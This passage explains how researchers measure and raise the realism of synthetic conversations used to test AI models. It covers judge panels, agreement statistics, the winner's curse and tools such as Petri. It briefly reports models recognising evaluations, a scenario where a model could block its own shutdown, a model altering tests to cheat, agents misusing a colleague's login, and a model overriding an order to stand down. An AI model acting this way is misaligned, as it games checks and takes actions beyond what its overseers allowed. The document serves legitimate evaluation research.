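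An author can turn at least one shared bias, position bias, into random error by shuffling the order of each pair separately for each judge. On RewardBench, all nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards whichever answer appeared first, while Menon's two judges favoured the second transcript. If all the judges on a panel read each pair in the same order, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

The judges in Kohli and in Yang and colleagues labelled sentences or chose the better of two answers rather than judging realism, so the correlation between judges' errors could be higher or lower when they try to spot synthetic conversations. Authors who use paired comparisons can calculate this correlation, since they know which conversation is synthetic and can count the pairs that two judges both get wrong. With a plausibility rubric, they would need human ratings to identify a judge's errors, because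 there is no answer key.

### Why do some panels do better?

Several studies have found that combining judges helps. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models that had the full grading context raised agreement with expert markers by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels rating sentiment and toxicity were less biased when their members differed in prompt and rating scale as well as in model.

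The second result is consistent with the correlation studies if the judges are biased in opposite directions. When one judge scores too high and another too low, their errors will partly cancel out, even if both are less accurate on the same texts.

Part of the apparent conflict also comes from whether the panel's vote is compared with its average judge or its best one. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their vote was right 72.0% of the time. The vote was 4.5 percentage points better than the average judge but no better than the best one.

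Some combinations of judges succeed because they use more than the judges' votes. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, a collection of everyday dialogues by professional scriptwriters. At each turn, a model wrote its own version of the next message, and five people rated how closely it matched the scriptwriter's in content and style. The researchers then trained a "mixture of judges" to predict those ratings.

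The mixture combines twelve automatic measures, although its name suggests a panel of models. Eight compare the wording or meaning of the two messages without using a judge model, and the other four are verdicts from different judge prompts. The best mixture's correlation with people's style ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.41 for the best single measure. For content it was 0.63, compared with 0.58. Subasic and colleagues report an improvement of about 30%, which is close to the average of the gains for style (49%) and content (9%).

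This mixture can correct errors that Kohli's panel could not. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, no weighting of their votes could produce the right answer. A count of overlapping words makes different mistakes from a judge model and doesn't favor fluent prose. Fitting the mixture to human ratings also determines how much weight each measure gets, so the mixture can correct a consistent bias.

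The learned mixture didn't always generalize to other conversations. On two other collections, its correlation with content ratings fell to 0.23 and 0.32, below several of the single measures. A different way of combining the twelve measures did slightly worse on UPHELD but much better elsewhere. The raters compared each message with one that a person had written for the same point in the dialogue, so none of these ratings was a realism score.

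Human ratings can improve an ordinary panel too. On one task in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a plain average of the judges scored 0.58, below the best single judge's 0.63, while an average with weights learned from data reached 0.65. A benchmark author who has no human ratings can't learn such weights or find out which judge is best. Without a panel, that author would have to pick a judge more or less at random, and a panel that provides only as much evidence as two independent judges is still better than that.

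## How can a panel's verdict be checked against people and real conversations?

A benchmark author can compare a panel's verdicts with people's on some of the same dialogues, or mix in conversations of known origin and count the panel's mistakes. Both methods require a measure of agreement, and the most common one gives very little information when nearly every dialogue passes.

### Why raw agreement misleads

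Suppose a panel and a human reader each sort the same 200 dialogues like the joiner's into "routine" and "test". Each passes 190 as routine and rejects 10, but the reader rejects only one of the ten that the panel rejected. They still give the same verdict on 182 dialogues, so their overall agreement is a high 91% even though they disagree about nearly all the rejections.

Two raters who each passed 95% of the dialogues at random would already agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how far the agreement exceeds this chance level:

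κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.05. If the panel and the reader had each passed half the dialogues, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 91% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.82.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this problem arises. The researchers generated 8,356 short scenarios about what might go wrong when AI agents do people's jobs, and had Gemini 3 Flash rate their plausibility from 1 to 5. GPT-4o then rated 370 of them. The two judges rarely gave the same score, but when the researchers grouped the scores into positive, neutral and negative, the judges matched on 366 of the 370 scenarios (98.9%). They could have matched that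 often if each had put all but two scenarios in the positive group and their exceptions were different, and kappa would then have been slightly below zero.

A lower agreement rate can be much better evidence if less of the agreement is expected by chance. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts on assistants' behaviour with the majority verdict of outside experts. They matched in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. This implies that they would have matched about 50% of the time by chance, so the judge had plenty of opportunity to be wrong.

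Kappa can also be low when raters are accurate, if few of the dialogues look like tests. Two raters who each judge 95% of dialogues correctly and make their mistakes independently will agree on 90.5% of them, however many look like tests. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the dialogues look like tests, but only 0.45 if 5% do. A low kappa on a benchmark where almost everything passes may therefore mean only that the sample contained too few bad dialogues to show how well the raters can detect them. Adding some dialogues that obviously look like tests solves this.

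### Judges that agree and are still wrong

Even a high kappa between two judges doesn't show that either is right. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two answers. They also gave 16 of the judges the same comparisons several times to measure how consistent each judge's verdicts were. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and chose the answer in one position about 62% of the time.

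Norman and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's replies, so high consistency was to be expected. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

This experiment compared each judge with itself, but judges that share a mistake will agree with one another just as much, so the author has to compare the panel's verdicts with something outside the panel.

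That comparison also has to be about realism. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges for agreement with people's labels on MT-Bench, where experts say which answer they prefer, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences moved them several places. If a judge's record doesn't carry over between two tests of answer quality, it is weak evidence that the judge can tell whether a message reads like one a joiner would type.

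Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume for three possible verdicts, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa probably includes them. An author who publishes both numbers should calculate them on the same dialogues.

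### What do people say about the same material?

In the workplace study, 45 workers from ten occupations also rated scenarios about their own jobs. Their plausibility ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.81 for the Gemini judge. Each worker rated ten scenarios and the judge rated all 8,356, so some of the gap may come from which scenarios the workers saw.

La Malfa and colleagues fairly conclude that both found the scenarios highly plausible. But the judge's average implies that it gave at least 81% of the scenarios a 5, so its scores are little help in telling the best scenarios from the acceptable ones.

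The same judge rated the scenarios as less useful than the workers did (3.38 against 3.70) and much less original (1.80 against 2.96), so an adjustment for one question, such as subtracting 0.8, doesn't carry over to another. Adjustments don't carry over between studies either. The judge and the human raters gave SchemeArena's scenarios almost the same average, while the outside judge in *Illusion of Alignment* scored dialogues 0.21 points above the students on a three-point scale. To measure how far a panel is from people on realism, an author has to ask people to rate the realism of that benchmark's dialogues using that panel's rubric.

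The workers read descriptions of situations, so their ratings don't measure whether a conversation's wording is natural. ImpactBench, which tests whether assistants support or undermine people's wellbeing, has human ratings of whole conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the users, who press the assistant for up to six turns. Ten experts from within the project rated the simulated user in 86 conversations, from 1 (very unrealistic) to 4 (very realistic). The average was 3.07, and they rated 70 of the users (81.4%) somewhat or very realistic.

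People involved in the project found almost one simulated user in five unrealistic. If the 86 rated conversations were a random sample of the benchmark's 48,540, the share of realistic conversations in the benchmark is probably between 72% and 88%. Each conversation appears to have only one rating, so we can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed.

The experts used the rubric to rate whether the user's intentions, language and reactions stayed plausible from turn to turn, not whether the conversation looked like a test. They also judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the assistant in 61 of the 86 conversations (70.9%). A real person might well argue like that occasionally, but a target model that repeatedly encounters such users has good reason to suspect an evaluation.

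Human labels can also help an author decide how to prompt the judges. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 transcripts by hand and compared several judge set-ups with those labels. A judge that scored one rubric item at a time matched the labels better than Petri's built-in judge, which scores every item in a single reply. They therefore used the one-item judge to measure how openly the target model recognised the test, and averaged the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A panel that rates plausibility, wording and signs of a test all at once may be losing accuracy in the same way, and adding another judge with the same prompt wouldn't necessarily restore it.

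All 65 transcripts had already been flagged for evaluation awareness, so the labels could reveal false alarms but not unflagged transcripts in which the target recognised the test. Having people read only the dialogues that a panel rejected, or only those it passed, will likewise reveal just one kind of error.

### Hiding real conversations among the synthetic ones

A human average of 3.07 out of 4 is hard to interpret because nobody knows what real users would have scored. They wouldn't have scored 4, since people sometimes mistake real people for machines. In a public game described in *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short spoken dialogues and decided whether one of the speakers was a person or a machine. They recognized real people as human in 87% of the English trials but only 70% of the Chinese ones. The nine voice systems in the test, which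 newer ones have since replaced, passed as human 7% to 31% of the time.

The rate at which real people pass as human is a better threshold than the 50% the researchers use. A system that passed in 70% of trials would have matched real speakers in Chinese but fallen 17 points short of them in English.

A benchmark author can measure how often a panel calls real conversations routine by shuffling them in with the synthetic ones and having the judges classify them all with the same prompt. If the panel calls 80% of the synthetic conversations routine and 90% of the real ones, the gap to explain is 10 points, not the 20 points suggested by comparing the synthetic rate with 100%.

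As in paired comparisons, the real conversations need to match the synthetic ones in subject, length and layout. They should also come from the same assistant where possible, because an assistant's writing style affects the verdict. Ahlqvist and colleagues used two sets of real conversations for their paired comparisons: 20 ordinary chats from WildChat and 20 sessions in which researchers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The Claude Code sessions are the closer match for a test of a coding agent. Another risk with old public collections is that the judges may have seen them in training.

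### Correcting the pass rate for the panel's errors

The panel in this example rejects some routine conversations and presumably passes some that look like tests, so 80% is not the share of dialogues that really look routine. To estimate that share, the author also needs a set of dialogues known to look like tests. Suppose several people pick out such a set and the panel passes 30% of it.

Let t be the true share of routine-looking dialogues in the benchmark, s the panel's pass rate for routine-looking conversations and f its pass rate for test-like ones. The pass rate the author observes, p, is a mixture of the two:

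p = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives

t = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the figures above, t is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or about 83%. In a benchmark of 500 dialogues, about 417 would look routine, and the panel would pass 375 of them. It would also pass 25 of the other 83, for a total of 400, which matches the number it actually passed.

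With these error rates, the correction raises any pass rate that is above 75% and lowers any that is below. It works however strongly the judges' errors are correlated, because s and f are measured on the panel's final verdict and so already include any shared mistakes.

The formula rests on several assumptions. Every dialogue must either look routine or look like a test, with nothing in between. The panel must pass routine-looking synthetic dialogues as often as it passes the real conversations, and pass the benchmark's test-like dialogues as often as the known ones. It must also pass more routine conversations than test-like ones, since otherwise its verdicts carry no usable information. Small departures from these assumptions can change the answer a great deal:

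| | Synthetic dialogues passed | Real conversations passed | Known test-like dialogues passed | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 80% | 90% | 30% | 83% |
| Less obvious test-like dialogues | 80% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Real conversations that look like tests removed | 80% | 95% | 30% | 77% |
| Very tidy synthetic dialogues | 95% | 90% | 30% | 108% |

The choice of test-like dialogues matters most. An author will probably collect obvious ones, such as exam questions from old benchmarks or the stiff version of the joiner's request. The test-like dialogues left in a carefully written benchmark are harder to spot, so the panel will pass more than the estimated 30% of them. If it actually passes 70%, only half the benchmark looks routine.

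Real conversations cause a smaller problem because some of them look like tests, such as the teacher's pasted exam question. The panel is right to reject those, so counting the rejections as errors makes the panel seem too strict and the corrected share too high.

A share of 108% is impossible, so an assumption behind it has failed. The panel passed synthetic dialogues more often than real ones, which could happen if the judges score fluent machine-written prose higher or mark real users down for half-pasted documents.

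Correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 500 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected 80% runs from about 76% to 84%. If the author measures the panel's pass rates on 100 real conversations and 100 test-like ones, the interval for the corrected share runs from about 73% to 94%. The interval is wider when the panel's pass rates for the two kinds of conversation are closer together.

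An author who can afford some human reading can avoid relying on a borrowed set of test-like dialogues. People read a random sample of the dialogues that the panel passed and another of those it rejected. Suppose they read 50 of the 400 passes and find that 45 look routine, then read 50 of the 100 rejections and find that 20 do. The estimated share is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

At three minutes per dialogue, this takes one reader five hours. The errors are measured on the benchmark's own dialogues, so nobody has to assume that another set resembles them, but the estimate can only be as accurate as the readers' judgments.

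### Comparing texts without a judge

A program can compare synthetic texts with real ones without a judge model or a human reader. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then measures how far the synthetic texts' embeddings are from those of the real texts.

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, did this for a benchmark of mental health conversations in which a model plays the patient. Their real material was 50 spoken conversations between users and a support chatbot called Amanda. They cut what the users said into 1,658 chunks of about 20 words, did the same with the synthetic patients' messages, and compared the two collections in three ways:

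- the cosine distance between a chunk and its nearest neighbour in the other collection, where 0 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction
- the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two clouds of points as a whole
- the Fréchet distance, which compares the clouds' averages and spreads

Vowels and colleagues tried four models as patients and found nearest-neighbour distances of 0.404 to 0.486, discrepancies of 0.017 to 0.024 and Fréchet distances of 0.056 to 0.076. They describe this as substantial overlap and conclude that the synthetic patients closely approximate real users.

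The four models were about equally close to the real users by this measure, which helped the researchers choose the cheapest. It is harder to judge how close they were. A nearest-neighbour distance of 0.45 would be excellent if two halves of the real collection were also 0.45 apart, but poor if they were 0.15 apart. The main results don't include that comparison, although it would need no new data.

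Splitting conversations into short chunks also discards their order. Real users may repeat themselves, drop a subject or disclose something serious in the last message, while a simulated patient reveals its problems on schedule. Every 20-word chunk could look genuine in both cases. The 500 dialogues that each contain exactly one mistake would pass for the same reason. Because embeddings mostly capture meaning, two collections about anxiety and relationships will also overlap somewhat, whoever wrote them.

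The original studies had excluded users at risk, so Vowels and colleagues compared the real conversations only with those of synthetic patients who weren't at risk. The distances are therefore no evidence of realism for the 160 of the benchmark's 200 cases that involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse.

A simple classifier would catch some differences that the distances miss. The author trains it on half of the real and synthetic conversations, using features such as message length, typing errors and the number of mistakes in a pasted document, and tests it on the other half. If it tells real from synthetic much better than chance, the benchmark has a pattern that a target model could learn too. If it fails, the author has ruled out only patterns in those features.

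### Are people a sound standard?

When judges must decide whether a person or a model produced something, the researchers know the answer, so they can score people like any other judge. In the speech game, accuracy ranged from 64.2% among players who knew least about AI to 78.8% among those who knew most. Younger players also did better, while gender and education made little difference. Li, Gao and colleagues found that nine off-the-shelf AI models did poorly at the same task. The researchers got better results by training a judge on human ratings of 18 features, such as rhythm, hesitation and emotional expression, and basing the verdict on those scores.

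This is weaker evidence for written conversations than it may seem. People identified the voice systems mainly by their mechanical rhythm, flat emotion and assistant-like manner, much of which a transcript removes. The systems were close to human level in logic and in remembering what had been said. Results with text are less consistent. In the 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, people were slightly better than the best models at spotting tests among the plain chats, but the readers in *EUDAIMONIA* mistook rewritten messages for real ones more often than chance.

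Questions about plausibility and natural wording have no objectively correct answers, so the standard is people's opinions, and people may disagree. In ImpactBench, four or five experts judged the same conversations on four of the benchmark's criteria. Their agreement ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for more than two raters. The experts were judging the assistant's behaviour, but there is no obvious reason to expect more agreement about realism. When experts differ this much, a panel's failure to match one of them is only weak evidence that the panel is wrong.

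Authors sometimes support their use of a judge by showing that it agrees with people more than people agree with one another. In K-Bench, six clinicians scored how the assistants had handled the conversations, and pairs of clinicians gave the same score 89.4% of the time. The judge, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time. Vowels and colleagues take this to mean that it applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did.

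That comparison favours the judge, because a consensus cancels out some of the individual clinicians' mistakes. Suppose three clinicians are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time. A fourth clinician will match their majority verdict 88% of the time, even if the fourth is no more accurate or consistent than the others. A fair test would take each clinician out in turn and compare both that clinician and the judge with the consensus of the rest.

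Which readers to recruit also depends on what the benchmark author wants to check. A kitchen fitter can say whether £1,850 is a believable price for the labour and whether anyone in the trade would lay out a quote that way. Someone who reads model output every day is more likely to notice that all 500 customers write in complete sentences. La Malfa and colleagues matched workers to scenarios from their own occupations, which suits questions about plausibility, but the speech results suggest that experience with AI matters more for noticing a machine. An author who needs both kinds of evidence should recruit both kinds of reader and report their ratings separately.

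## What happens when conversations are selected or rewritten to raise the realism score?

Benchmark authors often use a judge to improve their conversations as well as to measure them. They have the generator write several versions of a dialogue and keep the one with the highest realism score, or they have it rewrite low-scoring dialogues. The judge is then no longer an independent check, because the dialogues that remain are the ones it scored highly, including any it overrated.

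### Keeping the best of eight

Suppose a generator writes eight versions of the joiner's conversation and the author keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true realism plus the judge's error. If true realism and error are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 across versions, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

The highest of eight normally distributed values is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest-scoring version scores about 1.42 × 1.41 = 2.0 points above the average version. Realism and error each account for half the variance in scores, so on average the highest-scoring version is 1.0 point more realistic than the average version, and the judge overrates it by another 1.0 point.

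Selection is still worth doing, since the author ends up with a better dialogue. The mistake is to report the 2.0 as the improvement. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the author draws more versions:

| Versions drawn | Rise in the selecting judge's score | Rise in a held-out judge's score, half the error shared | Rise in true realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
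| 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

A held-out judge is one that took no part in the selection. If its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, its score rises by only 1.0, which reveals all of the first judge's overrating. But judges from different families share many errors. If half the variance of their errors has a shared source, such as a bias toward fluent prose, their error correlation is 0.5. The held-out judge's score then rises by 1.5, and the author sees only half of the overrating. This correlation lies between the figures that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found for strong judges on other tasks. If the judges shared all their errors, the held-out judge's score would show none of the overrating.

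The held-out judge also has to score some unselected versions, because otherwise a lower score may only mean that that judge is stricter. This is why Gemini's lower average in Liu and colleagues' study is hard to interpret.

An author can reserve one judge for the final score and lose little realism. Suppose there are three judges whose errors correlate at 0.5. If all three choose between the eight versions, the winner is on average 1.10 points more realistic than an average version. If only two choose and the third gives the final score, the winner is 1.08 points more realistic.

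Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the winner's curse on real transcripts. They used Petri, the auditing tool from Menon's study, and let its generator rewind a conversation and try again. A typical test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced eight branches. The target model judged each branch against 20 real transcripts. When the researchers used the same comparisons to pick and score the most realistic branch, its win rate was 25.8%. When they picked it with half the comparisons and scored it with the other half, the win rate was 17.6%. An ordinary test with one branch had a win rate of 8.9%, so using separate comparisons cut the measured gain by about half.

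With Claude Opus 4.8 as the target, the win rate appeared to rise from 2.0% to 4.6%, but none of the apparent gain remained in the held-out comparisons, where the rate was 1.6%. Even the held-out figures may be too high, because the same model judged both halves. Splitting the comparisons removes the effect of luck in the choice of real transcripts, but not the effect of the judge's own quirks.

### Filtering one message at a time

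Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a judge that filters the generator's output. This classifier reads each message or tool result and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten before the target model sees them. The developers also revised each scenario's instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing hints that nobody was watching, and moving opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation.

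They tried both changes on ten target models, and judges from three families scored how openly each target recognised the test. On Claude models, the median drop in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new instructions alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative drops, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 10.5% with both changes.

The study measured how often the targets mentioned the test instead of relying on the classifier's own score, which strengthens its result. If the classifier had merely approved messages that it wrongly found realistic, the targets would have kept mentioning the test. However, the developers had refined their changes by hand against this same measure, and it covers only awareness that a model states. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to have fallen too but has no concrete evidence of how much.

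The classifier is also meant to leave some clues in place. Unusual authority or contradictory goals may make a target suspicious, but the test may depend on them. An inconsistent tool result, by contrast, is a flaw in the simulated environment and can be removed without harm. Anthropic reports that the boundary between these two kinds of clues is not always clear and that the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

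### Real materials and scripted stories

Petri's generator normally invents everything the target sees, including its standing instructions, its tools and any code it must work on. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (March 2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave the generator a library of real examples to copy or adapt. They used five programming scenarios in which the user asks for a bug fix and says not to change the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. Across 50 conversations, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

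The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no significant change in how often it cheated by altering the tests. Perhaps realism doesn't affect this behaviour, or perhaps an evaluation with a win rate of 33% is still too recognisable for the added realism to have an effect. Kissane and colleagues suggest that models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in.

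Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the generator and the judge. Nobody used the judge to pick individual conversations, so the rise isn't a winner's curse of the kind in the example. But Kissane and colleagues recommend using the win rate for "hillclimbing", which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping whatever raises the score. This selects between methods instead of dialogues, and after enough rounds it will also favour whatever the judge overrates.

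Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In another scenario, the target has a chance to block its own shutdown after it learns that a new model is about to replace it. Even with the library, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

An ordinary chat has no code or tools to borrow, so its realism depends more on the user's messages. Kissane and colleagues gave the generator examples of real messages to imitate, with little effect. In a companion experiment, a base model, which is a language model not yet trained as an assistant, wrote the messages instead. The researchers showed it many real messages with a short description of each. Petri's generator could then describe a new message and have the base model write it. The scenarios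 tested sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

The win rate for the user's first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% target, but the win rate for whole conversations did not improve.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of transcripts before the change and 7% after, but it kept citing the harmful subject matter and the neat way the story developed. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat story. A neat story therefore seems to be evidence that a conversation is synthetic, while a harmful subject can make the judge suspicious of real conversations too.

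The joiner's conversation could have the same fault even if every sentence sounded like him. Suppose he pastes the quote, asks for a friendlier version, mentions that the customer will pay the full amount tonight, and asks whether it is ready to send. Each message is natural, but each makes the missing £300 matter more, and he types nothing irrelevant. A real joiner might leave after the first answer, or come back an hour later about a different kitchen. A filter that checks only whether each new message is plausible can approve them all, so the final check should cover the whole conversation.

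### Rewriting with the target model's help

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target model itself to identify what looked unrealistic. The generator drafted its next message or tool result, and a copy of the target explained what would make the draft look more like real use. The generator then revised the draft, and another copy of the target kept whichever version it judged more realistic. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of this process, and a knockout tournament then selected one of the four results.

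The win rate rose from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, from 2% to 7% with Claude Opus 4.8, from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5, and from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The targets also voiced less suspicion, although GPT-5.5 had voiced very little before.

Most of the gain came from critique rather than selection. With Sonnet 4.6, choosing between up to eight drafts without critique barely raised the win rate, while sixteen rounds of critique raised it from 9% to 34%. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that each critique removes a specific fault, whereas extra drafts are more samples from the same generator. The earlier example assumed that true realism varies as much as the judge's error. If all eight drafts have the same fault, true realism varies much less, and the winner will mostly be the draft that the judge overrates.

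The same model acted as critic, selector and final judge, so the generator may only have learned to write what that model scores highly. To check, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge some of the programming transcripts made for Opus 4.8, and had Opus 4.8 judge some of those made for GPT-5.5. The win rates changed, but the improvement remained under both judges. This is the held-out test from the example, and it rules out a gain that depends only on one model's scoring biases, but not one that depends on biases the two models share.

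Human ratings provide a check on shared errors. A researcher labelled the 65 flagged transcripts for evaluation awareness without seeing which method had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.33 lower with the new method. They were lower in 31 of 52 matched pairs and higher in 4. But the comparison assumes that unflagged transcripts show no awareness, which may be wrong.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the target inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, so that its standing instructions and tools were real. In programming scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, and combining it with the critiques gave all five targets their highest win rates.

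They then took the first message from each of 50 real programming sessions and had Petri simulate the rest. These messages were ordinary requests, with no temptation or threat for a judge to detect. Even so, when the judge compared each simulation with the original session, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The remaining clues must have been in how the simulated work unfolded.

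### Continuing a real session

A generator has less to invent if most of the conversation already exists. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026), Lim and Neo took 100 real programming sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection, and cut each one at a point where a test could plausibly begin. A generator then wrote the user's messages for up to three more exchanges, along with the tool results. The tests looked for overeager behaviour, such as using a colleague's login without permission.

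A judge compared each of 90 resulting conversations with 30 other real sessions, and their win rate was 42%. The original sessions scored 43% against the same 30, so the right baseline is 43% rather than 50%. Conversations that a generator had built from scratch scored 29%. A scan of all 900 conversations found five in which the target's text raised the possibility that the situation was artificial, and none in which it stated this outright. The same scan flagged one of the 100 original sessions.

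These results are encouraging, but the test had limits. The judge's input included the real opening as well as the synthetic ending, so the opening may have hidden weaknesses in the ending. About 92% of the variation in win rate came from the choice of starting session. Comparing only the new turns with the real turns they replaced would be a harder test. The 90 conversations also came from ten sessions, and the generator and the judge were the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which may be poor at detecting patterns in its own writing.

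### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get realistic user messages is to take them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, OpenAI's researchers analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each sampled conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Real people wrote the user's side, so it has no synthetic wording or plot to detect.

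GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real traffic. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Those groups included mathematics problems and programming benchmarks with obvious formats, so the contrast would probably be smaller with carefully written dialogues.

Replay is harder when an agent uses tools, because a new model may run a command that nobody ran in the original session. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.4 simulate the results. The simulated work won 11.6% of comparisons with the real work when GPT-5.4 had no extra help, and 49.5% when it could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

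The simulator and the judge were tuned alternately over eight rounds, which stops the simulator from relying on a weakness that the next version of the judge can fix. But the judge was also based on GPT-5.4 and had been used to tune the simulator, so a judge from another model family would have made the 49.5% result more convincing.

Most benchmark authors can't use this method with current data, because only the developer has the logs. The researchers therefore also tried WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. Estimates based on WildChat of how often new models would misbehave were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, which is useful but not much better than chance.

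Even OpenAI's data has gaps. The main sample left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so a joiner who uploaded his quote instead of pasting it would not appear. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since one that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. And errors in real quotes aren't marked, so someone has to find them before the replay can show whether the assistant catches them.

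### What does a filter remove?

People write synthetic tests largely because some situations rarely come up in real use. A realism filter can remove those situations first, because a judge may mistake an unusual conversation for an artificial one. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, it ranked harmful requests from WildChat as the least realistic, although real users had sent them. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so a judge from another model family might have kept more of these requests.

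Suppose 450 of a benchmark's 500 dialogues are everyday errands like the joiner's. In the other 50, the user knows about the mistake and wants help hiding it from the customer. A filter keeps 80% of the everyday dialogues and 30% of the unusual ones, leaving 360 and 15. If the target model fails 10% of the everyday dialogues and 60% of the unusual ones, its overall failure rate drops from 15% to 12%. The realism score rises and the model looks safer only because the filter removed a larger share of the unusual dialogues.

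Rewriting can cause a similar loss without deleting anything. Anthropic found that several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in Petri 2.0, probably because the opportunities came later and were less obvious, so some models never noticed them. In some of Lim and Neo's conversations, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so those conversations don't show whether it would have misused the login.

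Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how faithfully each conversation carried out its intended test. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1 after the rewriting. GPT-5.5 was also the critic, and only about 9% of its critiques mentioned the test's specific purpose, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The win rate still improved in conversations that stayed close to their purpose, so drift from the test doesn't explain the whole gain.

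Rewriting had different effects in two of the scenarios. In one, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The original version made this explicit, and every model refused to help. The more realistic rewrite made the market look like an ordinary online shop, and it exposed a failure that the original had not. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them before stopping itself a turn later.

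In the other, the target monitors emissions at a power station. In the original version, GPT-5.5 alerted the regulator on its own initiative and later overrode an order to stand down. In the rewritten version, emissions stayed within the permit, the manager was reachable and nobody ordered it to stand down. GPT-5.5 behaved well, but it no longer faced the situation that had led it to overreach. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for both Claude models and fell for GPT-5.5. Someone would have to read the transcripts to tell how much of that fall came from good behaviour and how much from the removal of the test.

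An author can avoid some of these problems by choosing the best of several versions within each scenario, instead of ranking the whole benchmark together, so that every scenario keeps its share of the benchmark. It also helps to compare unusual dialogues with unusual real conversations, because a judge that scores harmful requests as less realistic will then mark down both sides. The author should also check that each selected dialogue still contains its test. For the joiner's quote, a short program can confirm that the items still add up to £300 more than the total. A subtler test has to be checked by a human reader, or by a judge that wasn't used to make the conversation more realistic.
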